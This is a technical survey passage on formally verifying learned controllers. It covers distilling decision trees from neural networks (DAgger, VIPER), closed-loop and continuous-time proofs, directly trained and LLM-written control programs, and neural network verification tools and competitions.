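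A small error rate in the distilled tree can cause large losses. If the tree errs with probability ε at each of T steps, and one error spoils the rest of the run, the expected number of spoiled steps is about εT²/2. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 200 steps, that is about 20 steps, or a tenth of the run.

The remedy described earlier, having the teacher also label the states the student reaches, comes from a method called DAgger. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of distilling trees for traffic signals and simulated teams of agents. Trees that learned only from the teacher's runs did much worse than all the others.

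### VIPER

DAgger treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. Bastani and colleagues use a small artificial example to show why this is a mistake. The teacher walks left along a corridor and takes a different action at the end to collect a reward. A student that always walks left agrees with the teacher in every state except the last but earns nothing, while one that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere but reaches another reward that is nearly as large.

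Their algorithm, VIPER, weights each state by how much a wrong action there would cost. It uses two quantities that many reinforcement-learning methods already compute. Q(s, a) is the total future reward if the machine takes action a in state s and the teacher controls it afterwards. V(s) is the total if the teacher chooses the current action too. The weight is

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

the difference between the teacher's action and the worst available one. In the braking task, a vehicle 100 m away at 10 m/s can brake or coast for a tenth of a second with almost the same result, so the weight is close to zero. At 57 m and 30 m/s, coasting for a tenth of a second makes a collision unavoidable, so the weight is roughly the penalty for a crash.

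VIPER then works in rounds:

1. Run the current student and record the states it reaches. In the first round, the teacher controls the machine instead.
2. Label each state with the teacher's action, and add it to the states from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from this collection, choosing states with probability proportional to w(s).
4. Fit a new tree to the training set with a standard tree-learning program.
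5. After the last round, test all the trees and keep the best.

For the Atari game Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of ten runs each. They also proved that, with this weighting, the student's loss grows in proportion to T rather than T² if the student is accurate in the critical states. The proof applies to a version of the method for simpler kinds of student. Tree learning does not meet the proof's assumptions, so the evidence for trees is experimental.

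| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three scores are the highest possible. Nodes include both tests and leaves, so the Atari tree has 385 leaves. The weighting made the tree much smaller; without it, DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score on the same game. The Atari teacher worked from screen images, whereas the tree received seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle. A real machine would need another component to extract such numbers from its camera images, and a proof about the tree would not cover that component.

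### Three proofs

For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues proved robustness, meaning that the tree's action stays the same as long as no input changes by more than a certain amount. Each leaf covers a box-shaped region of states, so a short calculation gives the distance from a state to the nearest leaf with a different action. The calculation took under three seconds at each of five random states, and the distances ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. A leading verification tool for neural networks, applied to a network with the same seven inputs, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and ran for an hour on the fifth without an answer. Robustness is an open-loop property, so it does not show that the tree wins. The researchers could not attempt a closed-loop proof because they had no equations for the game.

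The researchers wrote toy Pong themselves, so they had its equations. The player's paddle is at the bottom of the screen, and walls cover the other three sides. They set out to prove that a ball starting in the upper half always returns there within 40 steps. Since each return counts as a new start, this would mean that the tree never loses. The solver Z3 found the fault described earlier, in which the paddle swings back and forth near the edge of the screen and misses the ball. Besides lengthening the paddle, the researchers found a way to repair the tree itself. They located the region where it chose a bad action and added a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer one. Z3 then proved the repaired tree correct. Each check took about five seconds.

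Their third proof concerns stability, meaning that the pole returns to upright and stays there. The neural network and the tree distilled from it both had perfect scores, but neither was stable, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. The researchers therefore replaced the neural network with a teacher from classical control theory, which computes its actions from the equations of motion. The new tree had three nodes, with a linear formula in each leaf. Using a close polynomial approximation of the physics, they proved it stable for small starting deviations, up to 0.03 in each of the four state variables. The proof took four seconds, but it applies only to this tree, which was not distilled from a neural network.

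### Following boxes through the loop

A verifier can check the closed loop by moving whole boxes of states forward in time. For example, the one-test tree has a threshold of 60 m and makes a decision every 0.1 s. If the vehicle starts 58 to 62 m away at 28 to 30 m/s, the verifier first splits this box of states at 60 m.

- Below 60 m, the tree brakes fully. A tenth of a second later, the gap is between 55.04 and 57.24 m and the speed between 27.2 and 29.2 m/s.
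- At 60 m and above, the tree coasts. The gap is then between 57.0 and 59.2 m, and the speed is still 28 to 30 m/s.

Every gap is now below 60 m, so the tree will brake fully until the vehicle stops. The most dangerous corner of each new box is the one with the smallest gap and the highest speed. Stopping from that corner takes 53.3 m in the first box and 56.25 m in the second, so both boxes are safe, and these two checks cover infinitely many starting states.

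The second box is slightly too large. It includes a gap of 57.0 m at 28 m/s, but a vehicle at 28 m/s covers only 2.8 m in a tenth of a second and is still at least 57.2 m away. Because of such extra states, a box that touches the obstacle may be a false alarm, but if every box is safe, the controller is safe.

In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) applied this method to 21 pole-balancing trees that they had distilled with VIPER. Bastani and colleagues had proved their own pole-balancing tree safe for the first ten steps. König and colleagues tried to prove their trees safe for 200 steps but could not do so for any of them. For 20 of the 21 trees, they found actual runs that failed, so those results were not false alarms.

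One tree with a near-perfect average score failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting states. A thousand random test runs would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of revealing the fault. The tree also passed the ten-step check, so a proof that covers only ten steps can miss the same faults as testing.

König and colleagues then used the failures for training. Their program traces each failing box back to earlier states from which the controller might still recover, and starts half of the new training runs there. They tested the method on trees trained without a teacher, although it works on any tree with ordinary tests. In one task, a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. None of the 12 original trees provably succeeded from every starting position. After up to five rounds of training, 53 of 60 attempts produced a tree that provably gets the car to the top within 200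 steps, compared with 46 of 60 when the extra training did not use the failures.

Pole balancing was harder. The average number of steps with a safety proof rose from 64 to at least 93, but no tree reached 200, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory. The trees' average score also fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. The researchers think the score fell because the extra training runs stopped at step 200, while the scored runs continued to step 500.

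### What happens between two decisions

Discrete-time verification of a decision-tree controller checks the system's state only when the controller makes a decision. A drone keeps moving between decisions, so it could leave its safe corridor and return before the next check. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina et al., 2023) presents the first verifier for decision-tree controllers that also covers the motion between decisions.

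For each control period, the algorithm computes one set that encloses every state during the period and another that encloses the states at the end of the period. It compares the first set with the unsafe region and runs the second through the tree to find the next actions. When the physics is nonlinear, a box of states bends into a curved shape, which the algorithm describes with polynomials and an error margin. Cutting this shape along one of the tree's tests is difficult, so the algorithm puts a box around it and cuts the box. Each cut can add states that the machine never reaches, and over many periods these can make the result useless.

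The jumps between a tree's actions also make verification harder. A typical neural controller gives similar commands in similar states, so a small set of states tends to stay together. A tree may command opposite actions on either side of a test, so a set that spans the test splits in two and the verifier must follow both parts. In the worst case, a tree with ℓ leaves produces ℓᵏ sets after k decisions. Schilling and colleagues verified a drone controller with 89 leaves over 30 decisions, where the worst case is about 10⁵⁸ sets. The calculation was feasible because most sets reached only one leaf. No algorithm can decide every case over unlimited time, even when the physics is very simple.

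The drone's tree was distilled by plain imitation from 500 recorded examples, so confidence in it rests entirely on the proof, which took at most six and a half minutes on a laptop. Other researchers had earlier verified the neural network it imitates by dividing the starting states into 16 parts, each taking between 10 and 59 minutes. These times are only loosely comparable because the tools were different.

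Schilling and colleagues print their pole-balancing tree in full, and it has only two tests. Every 0.02 s, it pushes left if the pole leans left by at least 0.014 radians (0.8°) or is turning left at 0.201 radians per second or faster. Otherwise it pushes right. The verifier proved that this controller keeps the pole up forever if it starts near upright, because the calculation eventually produced no new states. Verification failed in a preliminary attempt at the harder task of swinging up a hanging pole.

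### How much performance distillation loses

The performance lost in distillation depends heavily on the task. Ringer and Tokic distilled ten publicly available neural controllers into trees with at most 1,024 leaves. The table gives average scores for six of them, where higher is better.

| Task | Neural teacher | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Car in a valley | −101 | −102 |
| Pole on a cart | 500 | 488 |
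| Swimming robot | 355 | 355 |
| Lunar lander | 149 | 233 |
| Half-cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Two-legged walking robot | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees kept 56% of their teachers' scores on the half-cheetah task and 46% on the walking task. Ringer and Tokic suspect that 1,024 leaves were too few. Bastani and colleagues' half-cheetah tree lost only 4% of its teacher's score, but it had almost five times as many leaves, and its teacher scored less than half as much as Ringer and Tokic's. A small loss can therefore mean that the tree is large or that the teacher is weak, as on the lunar lander task, where the teacher was weak enough for the tree to beat it.

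Small trees can do well when the task needs only a few distinct actions. Chen and colleagues distilled traffic signal controllers in simulations of real roads in two German cities. Each junction had its own tree with at most 16 leaves. They adapted VIPER's weighting to teams, so that a state counts heavily if the worst combination of actions would greatly harm the team's performance. At seven junctions in Ingolstadt, the average queue measure fell from 23.0 with the neural teachers to 19.8 with the trees. At three junctions in Cologne it fell from 18.9 to 16.7, a difference within the margin of error. But when three simulated agents had to spread out over three targets without colliding, the trees' penalty was 18% higher than the networks'.

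A small tree can also waste leaves copying detail it doesn't need. For example, a neural braking controller might increase its command gradually, and a student tree with six leaves would use them all to imitate that curve, even though two are enough to stop safely. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) cites earlier work in which a method that searches directly for good small trees significantly outperformed VIPER. Another option is to combine several trees, as MoËT does. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, MoËT beat VIPER in both reward and agreement with the teacher.

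### A tree for a power grid

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) distills a controller for a simulated electricity grid with 14 substations and 20 transmission lines. The controller has 219 possible actions, most of which change how equipment is connected inside a substation. These changes redirect the current and can relieve an overloaded line without cutting off customers.

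The researchers recorded the teacher's actions only when at least one line was above 85% of its limit, to focus the student's training on difficult moments. They capped the tree at 100 leaves. Then they ran each controller on 100 scenarios kept out of training, each lasting up to three simulated weeks.

| Controller | Scenarios completed | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 3 | 1,821 |
| Neural teacher | 37 | 4,530 |
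| Decision tree | 59 | 5,584 |

The tree chose the teacher's preferred action in only 78.3% of test states, yet it kept the grid running longer than the teacher did. The researchers give several possible reasons. The teacher's training was incomplete, and it still chose partly at random among actions it rated about equally, whereas the tree always takes the same action in the same state. The task was also simpler than one would expect with 219 possible actions. The teacher mostly chose two of them, and a single leaf near the top of the tree covered 89.6% of the training samples. The result shows that a tree can outperform a mediocre network on this grid, but a better-trained network might well outperform the tree.

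In one scenario, the tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks but briefly loaded a line to more than 1.2 times its limit. The simulator allows short overloads, so this did not count as a failure, and the reward barely reflected it. It would matter to a grid operator because overheated lines can disconnect and start a cascade.

The tree's structure suggests how such overloads could arise. The tree mainly tests which equipment is connected where, whereas the teacher relied mainly on line loads. Engineers may find the tree's tests easier to discuss, but the same connections can occur under very different loads. Dmitruka and Freivalds did not formally verify the tree, and they recommend adding independent safety checks around it before any real use.

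### The student must be the controller in use

A proof about a distilled tree does not carry over to its neural teacher, because the two can have different faults. The toy Pong tree missed a ball that its teacher would have returned, and Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether the teacher had other faults of its own. The tree and the network can also choose the same action for different reasons, as on the power grid, so an explanation of the tree may be false for the network. To benefit from the proof, a manufacturer must install the tree itself and accept any loss of performance.

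*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) examined whether a proof about a distilled tree also holds for the original network when the two agree very closely. It studied teams of simulated drones that exchange messages while searching a 20-by-20 grid for targets. The trees had about 1,800 tests each and agreed with the networks 97.9% of the time. This level of agreement required 50 hand-designed inputs, such as the distance to the nearest target. Trees that used the drones' raw observations agreed only 78.2% of the time.

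The researchers analysed the trees with a program that calculates the probability of events in a model. For five drones, the calculated chance of a collision during a run was 0.3%, below the researchers' limit of 1%. This figure is an estimate because the behaviour of neighbouring drones in the model came from sample runs.

They then derived a limit on the network's collision probability:

p(network) ≤ p(tree) + Tε,

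where T is the number of steps and ε is the rate of disagreement. With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, the right-hand side is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. A probability can never exceed 1, so the formula guarantees nothing, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. To keep the network below the 1% limit, the two controllers would have to agree in about 99.997% of cases.

Collisions occurred in 0.2% of 10,000 simulated runs with the networks, close to the rate with the trees. This is useful evidence about the networks, but it comes from testing them directly and does not depend on the trees.

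*Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts a network exactly, producing a tree that computes the same actions, so a proof about either one holds for both. But a tree that reproduces every detail of a complicated network will also be complicated, so exact conversion can make a network easier to verify without making it easier for a person to follow.

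## Trees trained directly and controllers written as code

A tree can also learn by trial and error, without imitating a neural network. Other methods search for a controller and a proof of its safety at the same time, or have a language model write the controller as a program.

### Why hard tests block training

Most reinforcement learning relies on gradients. The algorithm estimates how a small change to each number in the controller would affect the reward, then adjusts all the numbers to increase the reward.

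This method fails on yes-or-no tests. Suppose a tree brakes if the gap is below 57 m and coasts otherwise, and the gap is now 60 m. Raising the threshold to 57.1 m doesn't change the action, so the method estimates that the threshold has no effect. Raising it to 61 m, however, would make the tree brake.

A soft test replaces the sudden switch with a smooth curve, for example

y = 1/(1 + e^(−(57 − d)/2)),

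where y is the weight given to braking. At 57 m the weight is 0.5, and at 60 m it is 0.18. Raising the threshold by one metre increases the weight at 60 m to 0.27, so the algorithm can tell which way to move it. But a soft tree blends all its leaves, much as a fuzzy controller blends its rules, and each test usually combines every input. Such a tree is hard to read, so researchers harden it after training. Hirota, Sane and Paleja (2026), in *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees*, describe the usual procedure, which keeps only the input with the largest weight in each test and turns the curve back into a switch.

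Hardening can ruin a good controller. The earlier slanted rule brakes if 1.9v − d is above zero. Speed has the larger weight, so the hardened rule is "brake if 1.9v is above zero", and the vehicle stops immediately, whatever the gap. If the designer had first rescaled both inputs to run from 0 to 1, the weights would be 57 for speed and −100 for the gap. Hardening would then keep only the gap term, which is never above zero, so the vehicle would never brake.

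Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, measured the information loss and proposed a remedy called SYMPOL. Their tree always acts through hard tests. The algorithm uses the slope of the smooth curve only to calculate how to adjust a threshold, so people read the same tree that training produced. The table gives average scores, where higher is better.

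| Task | Soft tree | Soft tree after hardening | SYMPOL tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 500 | 128 | 500 | 500 |
| Two-link swinging arm | −77 | −205 | −80 | −72 |
| Car in a valley | −4 | −10 | 94 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −310 | −1,343 | −323 | −191 |
| Lunar lander | −124 | −221 | −57 | 241 |

The SYMPOL trees averaged about 50 nodes. Distilled trees of similar size did better on the car (97) but much worse on the pendulum (−1,251) and the lunar lander (−197). No small tree came close to the network on the lunar lander. Training a tree directly is also less stable than training a network, because changing the test at the top of the tree can send most states down a different path. Marton and colleagues compensated by gradually increasing the amount of experience collected between adjustments to 128 times the initial amount.

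*Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also avoids soft tests, but by using a standard tree-learning program to improve the tree in small steps.

Reading one of the SYMPOL trees revealed a fault that its score did not show. The task was to cross a small grid, avoid lava and reach a goal that was always in the top right corner. The tree solved it consistently, but its tests only made it follow the wall and avoid lava. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the tree got stuck, and so did the neural controllers. Retraining with random positions produced a tree that recognised the goal and solved the new grids. The grid's designers had built it to provoke this kind of fault, so the researchers knew what to look for, but an auditor of a real machine might not.

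### Trees that output a short plan

An ordinary tree outputs only the next action. Hirota and colleagues' trees output the next ten, so that an observer can see what the machine is about to do. They tried two ways of using these sequences. In the averaging version, each action is a weighted average of the actions that the last ten sequences gave for that moment. In the forecasting version, the machine carries out only the first action of each sequence, and training makes the other nine match the actions it later takes.

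The trees were tested on a simulated lunar lander, in normal conditions and with strong wind, turbulence and noise in the engine commands. A score of 200 counts as solving the normal version and 100 as solving the windy one.

| Controller | Normal | Windy | Adjustable numbers (windy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 294 | 272 | 450 |
| Tree with one action | 288 | 248 | 75 |
| Tree with ten actions, averaging | 259 | 161 | 440 |
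| Tree with ten actions, forecasting | 297 | 229 | 506 |
| The same, started from a distilled network | 294 | 246 | 573 |

Averaging did badly in the wind because it kept the lander following plans that a gust had made obsolete. The researchers used a neural teacher for the most reliable ten-action trees, distilling it to get a starting point and then continuing training.

The plans also make the leaves harder to read. In normal conditions, the forecasting tree has two leaves and a single test that a person can follow at a glance. But each leaf holds 180 numbers, because it needs a nine-number formula for each of two engine commands at each of ten steps.

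The researchers could use a model of the lander's motion to run each plan forward and check whether it ended in a crash. They did this for one tree over 100 windy test flights, and the plans predicted an ending in 96.

| | Predicted crash | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 15 | 2 |
| Landed safely | 29 | 50 |

The forecasts caught 15 of 17 crashes, but only about a third of the alarms were correct. Overall accuracy was 68%, whereas always predicting success would have been right 82% of the time but caught no crashes. The alarms came about seven steps before the crash, or roughly 0.14 seconds at the simulator's 50 steps a second. Hirota and colleagues suggest that users could intervene during a flight, but nobody can react that fast. An automatic backup might react in time, and an engineer can use the forecast afterwards to find the leaf that was in control.

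### Searching for the best small tree

Another approach is to search for the best tree of a given size. Suppose a braking tree can compare the gap and speed only with whole numbers, which gives 130 possible tests. With three tests and four leaves that either brake fully or coast, the number of possible trees is 130³ × 2⁴, or about 35 million. With seven tests and eight leaves, it is about 1.6 × 10¹⁷.

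Optimisation programs can rule out most candidate trees of a given size without trying them, and can then prove that no tree of that size earns a higher reward than the one they found. But according to *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, these methods cannot solve most reinforcement-learning problems. The proof also covers only the average reward, so it doesn't show that the tree is safe in every state.

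### Finding a controller together with its proof

Verdier and Mazo (2020), in *Formal controller synthesis for hybrid systems using genetic programming*, search for a controller and a certificate at the same time. The certificate is a function V that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

- V is zero or less in every starting state.
- V is positive at the edge of the safe region.
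- Wherever V is zero or less, it keeps falling at some minimum rate until the machine reaches its goal.

V starts at zero or below and can only fall, so the machine cannot reach the edge, where V is positive. V also cannot fall forever within a limited region, so the machine must eventually reach the goal. Engineers call this correct-by-construction synthesis because the search accepts only controllers with a proof.

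A simplified version of the braking task shows how the search works. The vehicle starts at least 60 m away at up to 30 m/s, and its goal is to come almost to a stop. The controller applies a constant brake command u, and the certificate has the form V = av² − d. In a collision d is zero and v is not, so V is positive as required. While the vehicle brakes, V changes at the rate v(1 − 16au), so it falls if 16au is greater than 1.

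1. The search proposes a = 0.1 and u = 0.7. This pair meets the conditions in all the sample states, the fastest of which has a speed of 20 m/s.
2. A solver looks for a violation among all possible states, not only the samples. It finds one at 60 m and 30 m/s, where V is 90 − 60 = 30 although this is a starting state. The search adds this state to its samples.
3. The next candidate lowers a to 1/15, which brings V down to zero in that state. But 16au is now about 0.75, so V rises as the vehicle approaches, and the samples rule the candidate out.
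4. The search raises u to 0.95, which makes 16au about 1.01. The solver finds no violation anywhere, so the controller is proved safe.

The result is easy to check. At 0.95 of full braking, a vehicle travelling at 30 m/s stops in 59.2 m.

Verdier and Mazo's program works on a whole population of candidate pairs and can breed formulas of different shapes. For a pendulum on a cart, they fixed the shape in advance and found the controller

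u = −11.1θ − 9.3ω,

where θ is the angle and ω the turning speed, with u limited to between −6 and 6. Ten searches took 12 seconds on average, or three minutes when the controller could act only every hundredth of a second. A competing tool, which divides the state space into small regions, reportedly took 400 seconds and produced a controller with 26,340 regions. Both controllers come with a proof, but only the formula fits on one line.

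An auditor does not have to trust the search, because anyone can check the finished certificate with a different solver. But the search may fail. When controllers could act only at fixed intervals, Verdier and Mazo found no controller for two of their five test systems. The solver ran out of time on one, and 200 rounds of search produced no solution for the other. For a voltage converter, where the program also had to find the certificate's shape, only three of ten searches succeeded.

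### Programs written by language models

In 2018 Abhinav Verma and colleagues introduced programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning, in which the controller is a short program in a specially designed language. *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that this method still needed a neural network, which it trained first and then used to guide a search through similar programs. The special language kept programs simple but limited what they could express. Language models removed the need for both the neural network and the special language, because they can write a controller in ordinary Python and revise it based on how it performs.

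In *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025) keep a pool of 16 programs. A language model receives some of the better programs and pictures of what the machine did, diagnoses the failures and writes new versions. The budget was 2,000 requests to GPT-4o-mini, a small model. The neural controllers, trained with a standard algorithm, PPO, had the same number of simulator runs as the program search.

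| Task | Program | Neural controller |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, training cases | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| Lunar lander, new cases | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Car racing, training tracks | 98.1 | 99.2 |
| Car racing, new tracks | 96.4 | 94.5 |

On the lunar lander, a score above 1 means that every landing succeeded. The programs scored above 1 in training, which used only five cases, but not on new cases. With a stronger language model, the search needed far fewer requests. On car racing, GPT-5-mini matched the smaller model's final score after 346 requests and then reached a perfect score on the training tracks.

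Ahmed and colleagues gave a language model just 20 attempts at each of six Atari games. After each attempt, the model read a record of play and revised its program. In Pong, an early program moved the paddle towards the ball's current height, and the paddle kept arriving late. The model changed the target to the ball's predicted height five steps later and made the paddle follow it more closely. The score rose from −8 to +18 on the next attempt. The final program has about 20 lines of code.

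The programs beat PPO on three of the six games, even though PPO had trained for 20 million steps, and lost on the other three, including Pong. The best Pong program needed about 25,000 steps and seven requests. All six games together took 120 requests and 487,000 tokens (word fragments). The programs chose an action in 11 millionths of a second, compared with 77 for the neural controller. However, the reported scores are the best single game in each run, which favours programs that were lucky once. The programs also received a list of objects and their positions instead of the screen image.

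For simulated robots, the language model writes formulas for quantities such as body tilt and forward speed, and a numerical search sets the weight of each quantity for each motor. The half-cheetah program has 14 quantities and 84 weights. It scored 3,959, less than half of what Ringer and Tokic's neural teacher scored on that task, although the two set-ups may differ. The humanoid program scored 473 even though the robot typically ended up 0.44 m behind its starting point, because the reward also gave points for staying upright.

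Some of these programs now run on real hardware. *MEMENTO* (Sygkounas, 2026) evolved programs for a robot arm in simulation and ran the best one on a physical arm. In *HuGo* (2026), the program decides where a humanoid robot stands and reaches, while a separate low-level controller moves its body. *HuGo* notes that earlier robot programs mostly call ready-made skills, such as grasping. Someone who reads only the program therefore misses part of what determines the robot's movements.

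### Can anyone audit the code?

Short programs can be easy to prove safe. The braking program described earlier commands v²/(16(d − 2)), capped at 1. If the uncapped value starts at or below 1, it stays constant as the vehicle slows, because the squared speed and the remaining distance shrink in proportion. The vehicle therefore stops 2 m short of the obstacle. If the uncapped value starts above 1, the program brakes fully until the vehicle stops, which is enough from any safe state. This proof assumes the program reacts instantly.

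Neither Hu and colleagues nor Ahmed and colleagues proved any property of their programs. Hu and colleagues asked 20 graduate students with computer science backgrounds to review the code. The students said they could understand it and found the comments particularly helpful, but they were not tested on whether they could predict what a program would do.

Comments can also mislead. According to one comment in the Pong program, the paddle holds the centre position when there is no ball, but the code only stops it from moving, so it stays wherever it is. The program for Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird must fly through gaps between pipes, has about 60 lines and survived all 20,000 steps of its test, but the bird behaves the same whether or not three of the program's conditions hold. These faults are harmless here, and they remained because the search selects programs by score, which neither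 fault lowers.

Ahmed and colleagues found that successful changes usually added to the existing code, such as a rule for dodging bullets, so revision tends to make programs longer. Changes also often made programs worse, with 72% of games scoring below the best program found so far in the same run. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a new version is as safe as the last one. The instructions for the robot programs also allowed them to store information between actions. A program that does this can respond differently to the same inputs, so the auditor must also consider its history.

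Engineers can limit this growth by restricting what the language model may write. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes a system that converts generated programs into behaviour trees, a standard structure for robot tasks that constrains how the program runs. Without such limits, people may stop reading the code closely. Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, a guide for US defence software teams, cites research on large collections of code which found more duplication and declining quality in organisations that adopted AI code generation quickly without matching oversight.

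The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (DoW), set official procedures for AI-written code in *Accelerated Mission Software* (September 2026). The instruction treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" and holds developers fully accountable for it. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical or security-critical functions. All AI-generated code must also pass reviews and security tests that are the same as or similar to those for handwritten code, and teams must record which models and important datasets they used.

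These records would help an investigator after an accident. But the instruction exempts research and prototype software until it moves into acquisition or operational use, so an experimental flight controller could grow for years before the rules apply. The instruction's section on AI-written code also does not limit a program's length or require reviewers to show that they can predict its behavior.

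## Proving a neural controller safe, alone and in the loop

A verifier can check a single action of a decision tree by visiting each leaf. A neural network also divides its inputs into regions with a simple formula in each, but it can have far too many regions to visit. Verification tools therefore estimate the output over many regions at once. If the estimate is too loose, the proof fails even if the controller is safe. Verification is harder when the network steers a machine, because the error in each estimate carries over into the next.

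### Why each unit doubles the cases

Most of the networks in this field consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero. If z is a unit's weighted sum, including a constant, its output is

ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

The unit is off if z is negative and on otherwise. Fixing which units are on reduces the network to one linear formula, which is easy to check over a box of inputs. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for a network with 300 units.

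Many of these combinations never occur, but finding out which ones do is hard. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a solver for ReLU networks, and proved that verifying such networks is NP-complete. Running the network on a proposed counterexample is a quick way to check it, but no known algorithm can always find a counterexample, or rule one out, without taking exponentially longer as networks grow. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues note in the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) that verification still cannot handle the very large networks in many real-world applications.

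The problem is hard because ReLUs can encode logic puzzles. Take three switches, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each set to 0 or 1, and the condition "x₁ is on, or x₂ is on, or x₃ is off". The unit ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂) outputs 0 if the condition holds and 1 if it fails. For inputs from 0 to 1, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only at 0 and 1, so it can rule out values in between. A network that adds up many such terms can output zero only if some setting of the switches satisfies every condition. Deciding whether such a setting exists is the NP-complete problem 3-SAT. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 100 test networks of this kind. Their creator knew the right answers in advance, so the networks can expose faulty verifiers.

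A single decision tree avoids this difficulty because the work of verifying it grows only in proportion to its number of leaves. But adding the outputs of several trees makes verification hard again, because the sum can encode a 3-SAT puzzle. Each condition in the puzzle becomes a tree with three tests that outputs 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails. The total can reach the number of conditions only if all of them can hold at once, so checking whether it can is the same as solving the puzzle. An engineer who combines trees to improve performance may therefore make the controller much harder to prove safe.

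### Bounding a small network

Suppose a braking controller is a network with two units:

h₁ = ReLU(0.1v − 0.05d + 0.5)

h₂ = ReLU(0.05d − 0.5)

u = 0.5(h₁ + h₂)

An auditor wants to prove that the brake command u is at least 0.85 whenever the speed v is between 18 and 20 m/s and the gap d is between 20 and 30 m. The true minimum is 0.9, so the property holds, but the verifier has to prove this without testing every combination of speed and gap.

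The simplest method, interval arithmetic, finds the range of each unit separately. Here h₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.5, and h₂ between 0.5 and 1.0. The command is therefore at least 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.65. This bound is correct but too low to prove the property, because h₁ is smallest at a gap of 30 m and h₂ at 20 m, and the gap cannot be both at once.

The verifier can tighten the estimate by branching, which means cutting the box into smaller boxes and bounding each separately. The table shows the effect of repeatedly halving the range of gaps.

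| Slices | Width of each slice | Proved minimum command |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 m | 0.65 |
| 2 | 5 m | 0.775 |
| 4 | 2.5 m | 0.8375 |
| 8 | 1.25 m | 0.869 |

Eight slices prove the property. Five equal slices would also be enough, but a program that halves boxes goes from four to eight. Slicing works well with one or two inputs, but cutting each of 12 inputs into eight slices would produce about 69 billion boxes.

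Bound propagation can avoid the slicing by passing formulas through the network instead of plain numbers. Both weighted sums are positive throughout the original box, so both units are on, and

u = 0.5(0.1v − 0.05d + 0.5 + 0.05d − 0.5) = 0.05v.

The gap cancels out. The lowest speed is 18 m/s, so the command is at least 0.9, and one calculation proves the property.

No single linear formula describes a unit that switches within the box. If the gap ranges from 0 to 20 m instead, for example, the second unit switches on at 10 m. But ReLU(z) is never below 0 and never below z, so any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. The proved minimum command is 0.65 with α = 0 and 0.9 with α = 1. A leading tool, α,β-CROWN, adjusts such slopes automatically to get the best bound. If the bound is still too loose, the tool can branch on the unit, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases.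 Here each case has an exact formula, and both give a minimum of 0.9.

The difficulty of a proof thus depends more on how many units switch within the box than on how many there are in total. A program called ReluSplitter uses this to create harder tests. It rewrites a network so that more units switch but the network still computes exactly the same function. Two controllers that behave identically can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to verify.

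### What the tools can handle

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, tests verifiers on networks alone, with no physical system in the loop. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven tools completed the 2025 competition, which had 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets. The table shows the sizes of some networks in the 2026 competition, although the tools did not necessarily solve every problem.

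| Task | Inputs | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a simulated quadrotor | 6 | 275 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 |
| Recognising objects in small images | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million |
| Recognising objects in large images | 150,528 | 138 million |

α,β-CROWN won in both years. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple entry, which searched for counterexamples and then used bound propagation without branching, settled 1,551.

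A network's parameter count is a poor guide to what a proof about it achieves. Some properties of the largest network concern changing one pixel of one photograph. The safety certificates use far smaller networks, but their properties must hold in every state within the machine's operating range.

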